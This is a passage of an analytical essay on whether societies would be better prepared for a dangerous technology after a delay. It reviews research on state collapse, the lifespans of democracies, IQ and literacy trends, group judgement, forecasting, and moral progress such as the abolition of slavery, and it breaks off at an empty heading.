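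The rise suggests that something weakens states from within. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the archaeologist Tim Kohler says droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers", whose effect depends on the society's internal condition. The levelling off is harder to interpret. Old states may have learned how to survive, or they may have been sturdier from the start. If the fragile states all fell within 200 years, the average risk among the rest would be lower even though no state had improved. The University of Exeter's account of the research leans towards learning, since it describes societies that survived crises by reinventing themselves.

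*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022) simulates one way a state might weaken from within. As the population grows, more people compete for elite positions than the state can provide, until the state breaks up. The first states on large farming plains last about 500 years in the model, but their successors start with more people and last only about 200. The 200-year lifespan matches the period over which Scheffer and colleagues found the risk rising, but this is weak evidence because the modeller built the mechanism in. About 30% of the simulated states collapse this way, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires all collapse from within, since few rivals are big enough to conquer them.

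### What survived the fall of Rome

People can keep what they know after their state collapses. Italy lost the scale of Roman government when the empire fell, but Turchin and colleagues note that the polities in their Italian area kept writing, texts and coins, all of which they had before Rome became an empire.

Britain lost much more. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins describes in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) how people there stopped using coins in daily life, making pots on a wheel and building in mortared stone. Henrich's model suggests that craftsmen may have become too few and too scattered to keep up the harder skills. A simpler explanation is that they lost their main customers, the army and the towns. The skills survived on the Continent, and in the seventh century English churchmen brought masons from Gaul to build in stone again. Condorcet relied on this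 process, in which one people relearns from another what it has lost.

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that the collapse of a state has often been a relief to its subjects. He says most states have been hierarchies in which a few people dominate the rest, and that inequality makes them fragile. He points out that people grew taller after Rome fell. But plague and war had left fewer people to feed from the same land, and we can learn little about the people who died from the height of the survivors. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse, because states now have nuclear weapons and few of their citizens could feed themselves.

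### Democracy and state capacity

Voters in modern democracies can remove a failing government without destroying the state, a way of correcting mistakes that most premodern states lacked. *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) estimates how long democracies last. It places countries on a scale from −10, a full autocracy, to +10, a full democracy, and uses past changes to estimate the chance of moving from each score to every other. In a simulation of 100,000 full democracies, half had fallen below zero after 244 years, whereas half of all full autocracies had risen above zero after about 69. Lifetimes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 310 years for democracies. In the long run, the model reaches a balance in which some countries become democracies while others stop being democracies.

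A median survival time of 244 years offers limited reassurance, because a delay would have to rely on several democracies at once. If the risk were constant, each would have about a 13% chance of failing within 50 years. If ten faced that risk independently, the chance that all would survive the 50 years would be about 24%. The estimate is also a long extrapolation, since no country has had universal suffrage for anywhere near 244 years.

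The simulation treats the chance of each change as fixed, but Ben Garfinkel's essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) gives a reason to doubt this. Garfinkel observes that large states were almost always undemocratic for thousands of years, and democracy spread widely only in the last two centuries, alongside industrialisation. If rulers shared power because they needed the cooperation of workers and soldiers, automation could remove their reason to share it. Those who expect democracy to last can reply that rich democracies have rarely collapsed, and that a party with a good chance of winning the next election has little reason to risk a coup. But this evidence comes from a period in which states needed their people's labour, so it is a reasonable guide to the next few decades only if that need continues.

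In its annual reports, the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg has for years found more countries moving towards autocracy than towards democracy. The institute asks thousands of experts to judge matters such as press freedom and the fairness of elections in each country.

A country can become less democratic without becoming less able to govern. The political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman measure state capacity by combining indicators of how well a state raises taxes, keeps order and administers its territory. A ruler may strengthen the tax office while closing newspapers that would have exposed the government's mistakes. Such a state could enforce a ban on a dangerous technology effectively, but its officials would be less likely to learn that the ban was failing or no longer necessary.

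### Scale, records and shared causes

In Henrich's model, the risk of losing a skill depends on N, the number of people who learn it, and on how much is lost in copying. The modern world should rarely lose a skill that many people learn, because billions of people are in contact and good written instructions reduce the copying loss, so a skill can survive with fewer learners. Vaesen and colleagues point out that specialists can master more complex tasks because they practise fewer of them, but this shrinks the pool of people who can pass on each task. A world of eight billion may still have only a few dozen people who know how to run a particular industrial process.

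Societies do lose technical skills. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the United States had lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads. The government had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had made the material in the 1980s had retired or left. Engineers eventually worked out how to make it again, at considerable cost, and they could draw on the rest of the country's scientific knowledge, which was intact.

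Storing many copies of a record protects it only if the copies are unlikely to be lost together. If ten libraries each have a 10% chance of burning down in a given century, and the fires are independent, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten collections are in data centres on the same electricity grid, the chance of losing access to all of them is at least the chance that the grid fails. Modern societies share power supplies, finance and trade on a larger scale than Roman Britain did. When one country fails, others can usually help it recover, as when Britain sent to Gaul for masons, but a failure that spread through these shared systems might leave no country able to help.

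Records preserve facts better than they preserve institutions. A constitution can survive in every library after the courts have stopped enforcing it. Size and literacy also do not remove the pressures that broke up earlier states. Scheffer, quoted by the University of Exeter, says that modern societies cannot expect to be immune to these pressures, and mentions perceived unfairness and scarcity made worse by climatic extremes. Permanent loss of knowledge has therefore probably become less likely, while the decay of institutions remains common and its causes are more widely shared. After a fifty-year delay, people would almost certainly know more about a dangerous technology than they do now, but it is much less certain that their governments would be better able to act on that knowledge.

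## Whether people and groups reason better than they did

People who know more about a danger still have to draw the right conclusions. Whether they do this better than earlier generations depends on how well individuals reason, how well groups combine their members' judgements, and whether governments use the best methods available. One of these can improve without the others, since a well-educated committee can still defer to its loudest member, and a government can pay for a good forecasting method and then ignore the forecasts.

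### A century of rising test scores

Individual reasoning has the longest record, because psychologists have given intelligence tests since the early twentieth century. Test makers set the average score of a sample of the population at 100 and scale the results so that about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Later generations who take the same test usually average above 100. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries in the 1980s.

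*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries. IQ scores rose by 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013, or nearly 30 points in all. They rose by 0.41 points a year on "fluid" tests, whose puzzles need almost no prior knowledge (continuing a series of numbers, for example), and by 0.21 on "crystallised" tests of knowledge, such as vocabulary. Scores grew fastest between the world wars. Growth has weakened since the mid-1970s, and on knowledge tests it almost stopped after 1987.

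Much of this gain must be narrower than a rise in general intelligence. By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would score about 70, roughly the level below which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability, yet half the population of 1909 was not intellectually disabled. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer from this a general mental ability called g. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains on the tests less closely tied to g. Part of the rise also comes from people being more willing to guess on multiple-choice questions.

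Other likely causes of the rise in scores would also have helped people think better outside the test room. Pietschnig and Voracek have little doubt that education played a part. They also cite an estimate that American restrictions on lead added four or five IQ points from the 1970s onwards. If that estimate is right, the 48 years the United States took to act on leaded petrol made its people slightly worse at reasoning, including about leaded petrol.

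Flynn thought that schools and modern jobs had taught people to reason about abstract and hypothetical cases. He liked to cite interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria held with peasants in Uzbekistan in the early 1930s. Luria told them that there were no camels in Germany and that a certain city was in Germany, then asked whether the city had camels. One man answered that he didn't know, because he had never seen German villages. He may have been shrewd about familiar things, but he would not reason from a premise outside his own experience. If Flynn was right, many people in the twentieth century learned a skill they need for thinking about a technology that nobody has built yet. But a society can make most of this gain only once, and more schooling probably adds less after nearly everyone has learned to reason this way.

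### The reversal

In several rich countries, IQ scores have stopped rising or begun to fall. The best-known case is Norway, where for decades the army tested nearly all young men. The magazine Reason gives average scores of 99.5 for men born in 1962, 102.3 for 1975 and 99.4 for 1989. Some researchers blamed the decline on "dysgenics", the idea that less able parents have more children and so lower the next generation's ability.

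Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared brothers in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) to test whether a changing mix of families explained the decline in Norwegian IQ scores. If that were the only cause, the decline would not appear among brothers, since later-born sons do not get worse genes, but it did. The economists adjusted for birth order, for the tendency of an exceptional scorer's brother to be closer to average, and for a growing number of missing scores, mostly from men whose brothers had scored badly. The rise and fall within families then matched the rise and fall across the country, so the cause must be environmental. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, leave open what in the environment changed.

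It is less clear that Norwegians became worse at reasoning. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, looked separately at the three parts of the army's test. The rise until 1993 came mainly from puzzles with shapes, and the later fall from vocabulary and arithmetic. They attribute neither trend to a change in general ability. Young men with calculators get less practice at arithmetic, and a vocabulary test from the 1950s may contain words that few people now use. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, note that the army made the arithmetic part multiple-choice in the 1990s, the same decade scores began to fall. But as they point out, faults in a test do not rule out a real decline.

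Outdated vocabulary is a less likely explanation for the German results. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared 19,474 pupils, aged about 15, who had completed sequences of geometric figures in 2012, 2018 or 2022. Scores fell by about five IQ points over the decade, on a kind of puzzle that had shown some of the largest gains in the past. Most of the fall came before 2018, so the pandemic cannot explain it. The psychologists found that no particular puzzles had become harder relative to the others. However, pupils used paper in 2012 and computers afterwards, and this check would miss a change that made all the puzzles equally harder.

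IQ scores are still rising in some places. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, report gains in Austria between 2005 and 2018. A newer meta-analysis, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, finds trends ranging from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability tested. People now seem to be getting better at some mental tasks and worse at others, rather than improving or declining overall.

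### Literacy and numeracy

Reading and arithmetic are closer to what citizens need to judge public questions. In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested adults in 31 countries and economies, 27 of which had taken part before. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports that over about a decade, literacy improved in two of those 27, held steady in 14 and declined in 11. Numeracy improved in eight, held steady in 12 and declined in seven.

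The averages don't show the widening gap between the most and least skilled adults. According to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024), the weakest 10% of adults did worse in most countries while the best 10% improved. This gap matters more if voters have to judge what experts propose to do about a technology than if a few experts decide. Lrytas' *Nauja ataskaita apie suaugusiųjų įgūdžius* (2026), a Lithuanian news report on a later OECD analysis, says that on average 31% of adults have low basic skills, meaning they struggle to find clearly stated information in a short text.

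The OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026) gives the lowest averages yet for 15-year-olds in reading and mathematics. NDTV's *Are Teenagers Becoming Weaker Readers In Digital Age?* reports that the reading average fell from 489 points in 2015 to 461 in 2025, and that 25 points is equivalent to more than a year of learning. The decline began before the pandemic in many countries. These teenagers will be 40 in 2050, so unless they catch up as adults, delaying a technology by a few decades would leave decisions about it to an electorate that reads less well than today's.

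### Intelligence and wise reasoning

Unlike test questions, which supply the relevant information and have one right answer, political decisions usually involve missing information and people who want different things. The psychologist Igor Grossmann studies "wise reasoning" about such cases, by which he means recognising the limits of one's knowledge, expecting circumstances to change, considering other people's viewpoints and looking for compromise. He and his colleagues describe a conflict to people, ask how it will develop, and have raters score the answers for these features.

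Wise reasoning scores follow a different pattern from IQ. In 2010 Grossmann's team reported that older Americans reasoned more wisely about social conflicts than younger ones did, even though fluid intelligence declines with age. In 2013 they found that wise reasoning was associated with greater well-being, whereas intelligence was not. Grossmann and Ethan Kross then showed in 2014 that people reason more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own. The difference disappeared when people thought about their own situation as an outsider would. This is discouraging for governments, which mostly have to reason about their own disputes, but it suggests that better procedures could help even if people became no more intelligent.

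Grossmann's methods are too recent to show whether people reason more wisely than they did in 1900. His criteria are also open to dispute, since compromise is sometimes a mistake. But his work does establish that a rise or fall in IQ is poor evidence of a similar change in wisdom.

### When a majority beats its members

A group can judge better than any of its members. Condorcet proved this for a simple case in 1785, ten years before his book on progress appeared. Suppose that each of n people, where n is odd, answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

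P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. The sum adds up the chances of every possible correct majority. With three people who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 11 such people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

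This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, also works in reverse. On questions that mislead most people, adding voters makes the group less likely to be right. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is right about 25% of the time in a group of 11 and about 2% of the time in a group of 101.

The assumption of independence matters as much as individual accuracy. Suppose that 10 of the 101 people who are right 60% of the time take their answer from the same newspaper, which is also right 60% of the time. The majority's accuracy drops from 98% to about 92%. If 30 of them follow the newspaper, their 30 votes reflect only one opinion, and the majority's accuracy drops to about 61%, hardly better than asking one person. When the newspaper is wrong, at least 51 of the other 71 people must be right to outvote its readers, which happens less than 3% of the time. Without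 the readers, those 71 would have a correct majority about 96% of the time.

Education may have raised p over the past century, but national newspapers, broadcasting and common training have given people more sources in common. The theorem does not show which effect was larger. Experimental results are also mixed on whether contact between people makes groups less accurate. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts about Switzerland several times. Students who saw one another's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's accuracy did not improve. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that groups became more accurate when no single person had an outsized influence on the rest.

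### Collective intelligence

Real groups also divide up work, argue and negotiate. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether some groups are better across such tasks, as some people are across different tests. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, called c, accounted for more than 40% of the variation. It also predicted how well groups did on a later task, such as playing draughts against a computer. The intelligence of a group's members predicted c only weakly. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes and shared speaking turns more equally.

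Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence in 2017 and found little support for a single factor behind group performance. Scores on many of the tasks were only weakly related to such a factor, and they showed that a few groups making no effort could make it look as if groups had a general ability by doing badly on every task. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that in their own experiments, members' IQ explained most of the differences between groups.

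Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with data on 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. The larger sample makes the factor harder to dismiss as a fluke, though several of the researchers who first proposed it also worked on this reply. The practical advice, such as giving quieter committee members more time to speak, does not depend on c being real. But the experiments compare groups with their contemporaries, so they cannot show whether committees have improved since the 1925 conference on leaded petrol.

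### Weather and recessions

Forecasts are a better test of change over time because they can be compared with what happened. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported in 2015 that weather forecasts three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Satellites and faster computers made much of this possible, and AI models have recently added to it, so the improvement does not mean that meteorologists think more clearly than their predecessors. But they did build a system that let them keep finding errors in their forecasts.

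Economists have no such record of predicting recessions. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund found in 2001 that the average private forecast had predicted only two of 60 recessions in the 1990s a year in advance. In 2018 he, Zidong An and João Tovar Jalles examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters usually expected a recession year to differ from other years, but badly underestimated the recession's severity until the year was almost over. Official and private forecasts were virtually identical, so a government would have gained little by consulting both, just as a group gains little accuracy by adding people who all rely on the same information.

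Fast feedback explains part of the contrast. Suppose a forecaster says "70%" whenever the true chance is 60%. Over 100 such forecasts, the event will happen about ten times fewer than predicted, which is twice the typical variation from luck and good reason to suspect a mistake. Making 100 forecasts takes a little over three months at one a day, but a century at one a year. The structure of an economy also changes, and people react to economic forecasts, whereas the atmosphere follows the same physics every day and is unaffected by forecasts. Someone trying to foresee the effects of an unprecedented technology is much closer to the economist's position, and may get no feedback until it is too late to use it.

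### Tetlock's tournaments

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored tens of thousands of political forecasts that 284 experts had made over about two decades. On average the experts barely beat chance, and simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue did better. Experts who drew on many ideas outperformed those who explained everything with one big theory.

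Tetlock and Barbara Mellers then entered a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and border clashes, mostly less than a year ahead. The organisers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

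Their Good Judgment Project won clearly. Less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and working in teams helped too. The best 2% of volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, mostly stayed good in later years, so their success was not just luck. The project also gave more weight to people with good records and moved the combined forecast further from 50%. To see why moving it can help, suppose three people start at 50% and each moves to 70% on separate evidence. Someone with all three pieces of evidence should be at about 93%. But if all three had read the same report, 70% would be right, and moving the forecast further would make it worse.

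These gains are evidence that people can learn to judge better within a few years, but much weaker evidence that they can learn to judge the distant future better. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues analysed forecasts for up to 25 years ahead and found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought superforecasters and experts together to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median expert said 6% and the median superforecaster 1%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, and there are no past human extinctions to help decide which group deserves more weight.

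### What governments adopted

Governments have been slow to use even simple methods. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 1964 Kent published a proposal for tying such words to numbers. A 2015 directive set standard ranges for all of American intelligence, defining "likely", for example, as 55% to 80%. By the measure used earlier for hazards, the lag was 51 years, even though the improvement needed no new technology.

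Forecasting markets, in which people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, have faced more difficulty. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned market on political events in the Middle East a day after two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. American intelligence agencies ran an internal market from 2010 to 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed officials about why it had never caught on, and put much of the blame on bureaucratic obstacles. Britain started its own internal platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020, and *The Economist* reported a year later that 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries had used it.

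Traditional analysts can forecast well. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious. They could do this only because a manager had required his analysts to state probabilities as numbers. Most governments do not publish scored forecasts, let alone a record of which decisions the forecasts changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether better methods have led to better policy.

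## Whether moral views improve

Moral views can't be checked against events the way forecasts can, so people usually judge past views by comparing them with their own. People today grew up with the values that history happened to produce, so history would seem to have moved towards better values wherever it ended up. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, calls it "trivial that values have historically trended toward modern values".

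Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they count it as a loss when a happy life never begins. By that standard, the same history may include an enormous step backwards, because families have shrunk over the past two centuries. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the United States would have over a billion people today if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Few people regret that those extra hundreds of millions were never born, but that may only show that few people are total utilitarians.

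### Yardsticks that do not assume the answer

Some ways of judging a moral change depend less on the judge's own values. One is to check whether the change makes people more consistent in applying the same principle to like cases. When American colonists were demanding liberty in 1775, Samuel Johnson asked why the loudest demands came from slave drivers. His criticism relied only on the colonists' own principle. But people can become more consistent by adopting worse views. In the 1850s, the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh concluded that if slavery was good for black labourers, it would be good for white ones too.

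A moral view may also rest on a factual mistake. Courts in early modern Europe executed tens of thousands of people as witches, and many judges believed that the accused had killed their neighbours by magic. Once people gave up that belief, they no longer had a case for the executions. An observer can call this an improvement without taking a position on the death penalty.

Another test is whether the people affected had a say. This test is less neutral, because defenders of hierarchy deny that everyone is entitled to one, but in practice it still exposes errors. For example, slaveholders claimed that their slaves were content, but the slaves' own accounts and the number of runaways showed that this was false.

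Finally, a view is suspect if its defenders have to protect it from criticism. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them, and Southern postmasters refused to deliver abolitionist pamphlets. Surviving open criticism is weaker evidence for a view than needing protection is against it, since the critics may share the defenders' prejudices. In 1927, after decades of public debate about eugenics, the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law by eight votes to one.

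The defence of slavery did badly on all these tests, so there are reasons beyond modern taste to believe that abolition was an improvement. Many other changes since 1800, such as smaller families, are much harder to judge this way.

### What might drive improvement

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that reasoning widens moral concern. Natural selection first gave people concern for their relatives and those who return favours. Because they lived in groups, they also had to defend their conduct to others. "It benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they learned to give reasons anyone in the group could accept. But if a man's interests do not count for more merely because they are his, it is hard to explain why his tribe's interests should count for more merely because it is his tribe. Singer thought this reasoning would extend concern from family to nation,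 then to all of humanity and eventually to animals.

The disputed step is extending moral concern from neighbours to strangers. Someone can consistently hold that all people should favour their own tribe, just as most people think all parents should favour their own children. Rejecting this view requires the judgement that tribal membership does not matter morally, which does not follow from logic alone.

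Buchanan and Powell (2016), in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, explain why people might make that judgement at some times and not at others. Strangers could infect or kill our ancestors, but could also trade with them and marry them. Buchanan and Powell think people therefore evolved to adjust their morality to their surroundings. People who grow up amid signs of threat from other groups reserve full concern for their own group, while those who grow up in safety can develop a more inclusive morality.

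On this theory, regression requires only that people feel threatened. *Naturalizing Moral Regression*, a chapter of the philosophers' later book, argues that ordinary biases and bad information can convince people of a danger that does not exist, which can lead them to abandon an inclusive morality. It also describes how the false belief can become true when one group turns on a neighbour it wrongly thinks is hostile and the neighbour responds in kind.

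Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, objects that security cannot explain why men came to treat women better. He argues that men had oppressed women because men had more power and could ignore what women wanted, not because they saw women as a dangerous enemy.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives the powerless a larger role in moral progress. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which reports on one of her lectures, recounts her example of John Newton, who worked in the slave trade. He was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade at the time, and he looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. It took a social movement, and more than his private conscience, to make him see what he had done.

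Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, also treats moral principles as something people can test through "experiments in living". Her main case is emancipation. In 1834 Britain freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies but made most of them work for their former masters as "apprentices", largely without pay. It ended this arrangement in 1838. Jamaica's sugar output then fell sharply, and many planters concluded that emancipation had failed. But many of the freed people had left the plantations to farm for themselves, and to them the same fall was a sign of success. Anderson argues that people are more likely to correct their moral biases if everyone affected helps to set up the experiment and interpret its results.

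### Huemer's argument from convergence

The philosopher Michael Huemer draws the bolder conclusion from this history that liberalism is objectively correct and that people have been discovering this, much as they discovered the age of the earth. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the individual's dignity and opposes gratuitous violence. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) points out that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Most governments have renounced torture, every country has outlawed slavery, and women have won the vote almost everywhere. He thinks so many changes toward liberalism cannot be a coincidence, and that the best explanation is that people are discovering it is correct.

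Moral views can improve without anyone seeing the whole truth. In each generation, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of their society's errors. Their views differ only slightly from accepted opinion, because larger departures are hard to take seriously. In the seventeenth century, for example, John Locke argued that the state should tolerate other religions, but not atheists. Huemer expects such reformers to prevail because they tend to reason better than their opponents and hold more influential positions. The next generation starts from the new norm and can see that atheists deserve toleration too.

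Even if Huemer is right that moral views tend to improve, his account gives little indication of how quickly. Slavery lasted for thousands of years among people with the same capacity for moral insight, so a real tendency towards moral truth could produce very little progress in a century. One of the trends he cites has also weakened. He wrote that democracy "appears poised to take over the globe", but V-Dem's annual reports indicate that it has been declining.

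Cofnas explains the convergence without appealing to moral truth. Most people dislike being beaten, robbed or ruled by force, whatever the moral facts are. In his account, early foragers overthrew domineering leaders and kept one another roughly equal. Farming then brought back hierarchy, and militaristic societies exterminated or absorbed their egalitarian neighbours. When ordinary people later gained some power, they used it to demand better treatment. As violence became rarer, people also grew less used to it and found it more upsetting, which increased their sympathy for its victims. Cofnas argues that empathy evolved because it helped people reproduce, and that neither empathy nor self-interest is a guide to moral truth. He concludes that convergence is not evidence for Huemer's view, though he does not claim to have disproved it.

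The changes were also less independent of one another than Huemer's argument requires. Forethought notes that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. Their abolitions add little evidence that slavery is wrong, just as thirty voters who copy one newspaper do little to make a majority more accurate.

### Whether abolition was likely

In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems and sermons against the trade spread across Britain within a few years, while campaigners petitioned Parliament and boycotted sugar grown by slaves. A conservative backlash against the French Revolution stalled the campaign, but it revived in the early nineteenth century, helped by the resistance of enslaved people. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery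 in 1833.

Some scholars think economic change made the abolition of slavery likely. The bishop Gregory of Nyssa had condemned slavery on moral grounds in the fourth century without starting a movement. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argued in 2010 that people lacked a practical alternative to slavery until the eighteenth century. Once wage labour was common, they could see that an economy might prosper without slaves. If he is right, abolition resembles the phase-out of CFCs, where a workable substitute made it much easier to act on a warning.

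But lost profits do not explain why Britain gave up slavery. In *Econocide* (1977), the historian Seymour Drescher argued that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. Industrial economies can also use slaves, as Nazi Germany did when it forced about 12 million foreigners to work.

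In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown attributes the timing of Britain's abolition campaign, which began in the late 1780s, to the American Revolution and its aftermath. During the war, each side had accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery, and after Britain's defeat some Britons saw abolition as a way to restore their country's moral standing. If Britain had kept the colonies, abolitionists would also have had to overcome opposition from American planters.

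MacAskill used Brown's history in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition might never have happened. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Brown about this, explains the argument: if abolition had been inevitable, several lasting moral campaigns against slavery should have arisen independently. Only one did, although people in many civilisations questioned slavery and slaves periodically attacked it.

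This is weaker evidence than it looks, because industrialisation also began only once, in the same country and at about the same time. If industry and wage labour lead to abolition, one would expect a single original movement, since it spread before other societies had industrialised and could produce their own. Revolt was also an important second route to abolition. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in 1791 and forced officials there to declare abolition in 1793. France extended abolition to its other colonies in 1794, but Napoleon reversed it in 1802. Economic change probably made a successful movement possible without guaranteeing one or fixing its date. The date mattered a great deal, because ships were taking about 80,000 people a year from Africa in the last quarter of the eighteenth century.

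### Regression and neglect

The century before the London committee is hard to describe as moral progress. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery that appealed to the Golden Rule. According to estimates in the SlaveVoyages database, ships carried off about 1.9 million Africans in the seventeenth century and about 6.5 million in the eighteenth, the century of the Enlightenment. Europeans had gained the ships, plantations and customers to expand a trade that most of them already thought acceptable. The response lag from the Germantown protest to the act of 1833 was 145 years, longer than for asbestos.

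Moral views can also worsen quickly in a well-educated country. Jews had full legal equality throughout the German Empire from 1871. The Nazi government took away their citizenship in 1935, and by 1945 Germany and its collaborators had murdered about six million Jews. Jews made up less than 1% of Germany's population and posed no danger to it, so the Nazis' propaganda fits Buchanan and Powell's account of an imagined threat. The case fits Huemer's account less well, because he expects educated and influential people to judge moral questions better than others do. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the killing had doctorates. Huemer could reply that twelve years barely interrupt a trend of several centuries. But the regime ended because foreign armies defeated it, not because Germans reformed it, and those armies could have lost.

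With industrial animal farming, attitudes may have improved while treatment got worse. Cofnas observes that people worldwide have become more concerned about animal welfare. Yet factory farming did not exist in 1900, and Forethought reports that by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year, or about nine for every person alive. How bad this is depends on what animals feel and how much their feelings matter, but anyone who condemns cruelty to dogs will struggle to explain why cruelty to pigs is different.

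*Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) draws on abolition for guidance on ending animal farming. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out a serious limit to this comparison. Enslaved people could revolt and testify, and women could march for the vote, but chickens cannot organise. People not yet born cannot organise either, and they have the most to lose from an existential catastrophe.

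### Cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks modern values may be getting steadily worse at sustaining the societies that hold them. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures stay workable much as species do, because those with harmful habits die out and their neighbours replace them. This requires many different cultures, strong selection and fairly slow change. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which faced frequent war, famine and disease. Most of the world now shares the norms of a single elite, cultures rarely die out, and activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with whether the result will last. Business practices still improve because people can easily vary them one at a time. Norms about matters such as marriage and children are harder to vary, so mistakes can build up.

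Hanson's clearest example is falling fertility. He expects population and innovation to decline until insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, dominate the world in a few centuries. If today's roughly 400,000 Amish doubled every twenty years, as Hanson says such groups have, they would number about 13 million in a century and about 400 million in two. A hundred-year delay would end long before such groups became dominant, but drift would continue throughout it.

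*Trying to understand Hanson's cultural drift argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks by whose standard it would be bad if the Amish replaced a liberal culture that has too few children. The post argues that selection would be working as it should, and that anyone who regretted the outcome would be judging it by liberal values. A commenter replies that people who value their culture have good reason to want it to survive. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a more sympathetic essay, doubts the forecast because it projects population trends for centuries while technology changes quickly.

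A culture's survival is also a poor measure of its morality. If Cofnas is right about early farming societies, militaristic hierarchy spread through the same kind of selection that Hanson wants to bring back. Hanson's argument is more convincing as a point about feedback. A society that adopts a mistaken norm may not discover the mistake for generations, so it has even less chance to learn than an economist who forecasts one recession a decade.

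### Whether reflection would bring agreement

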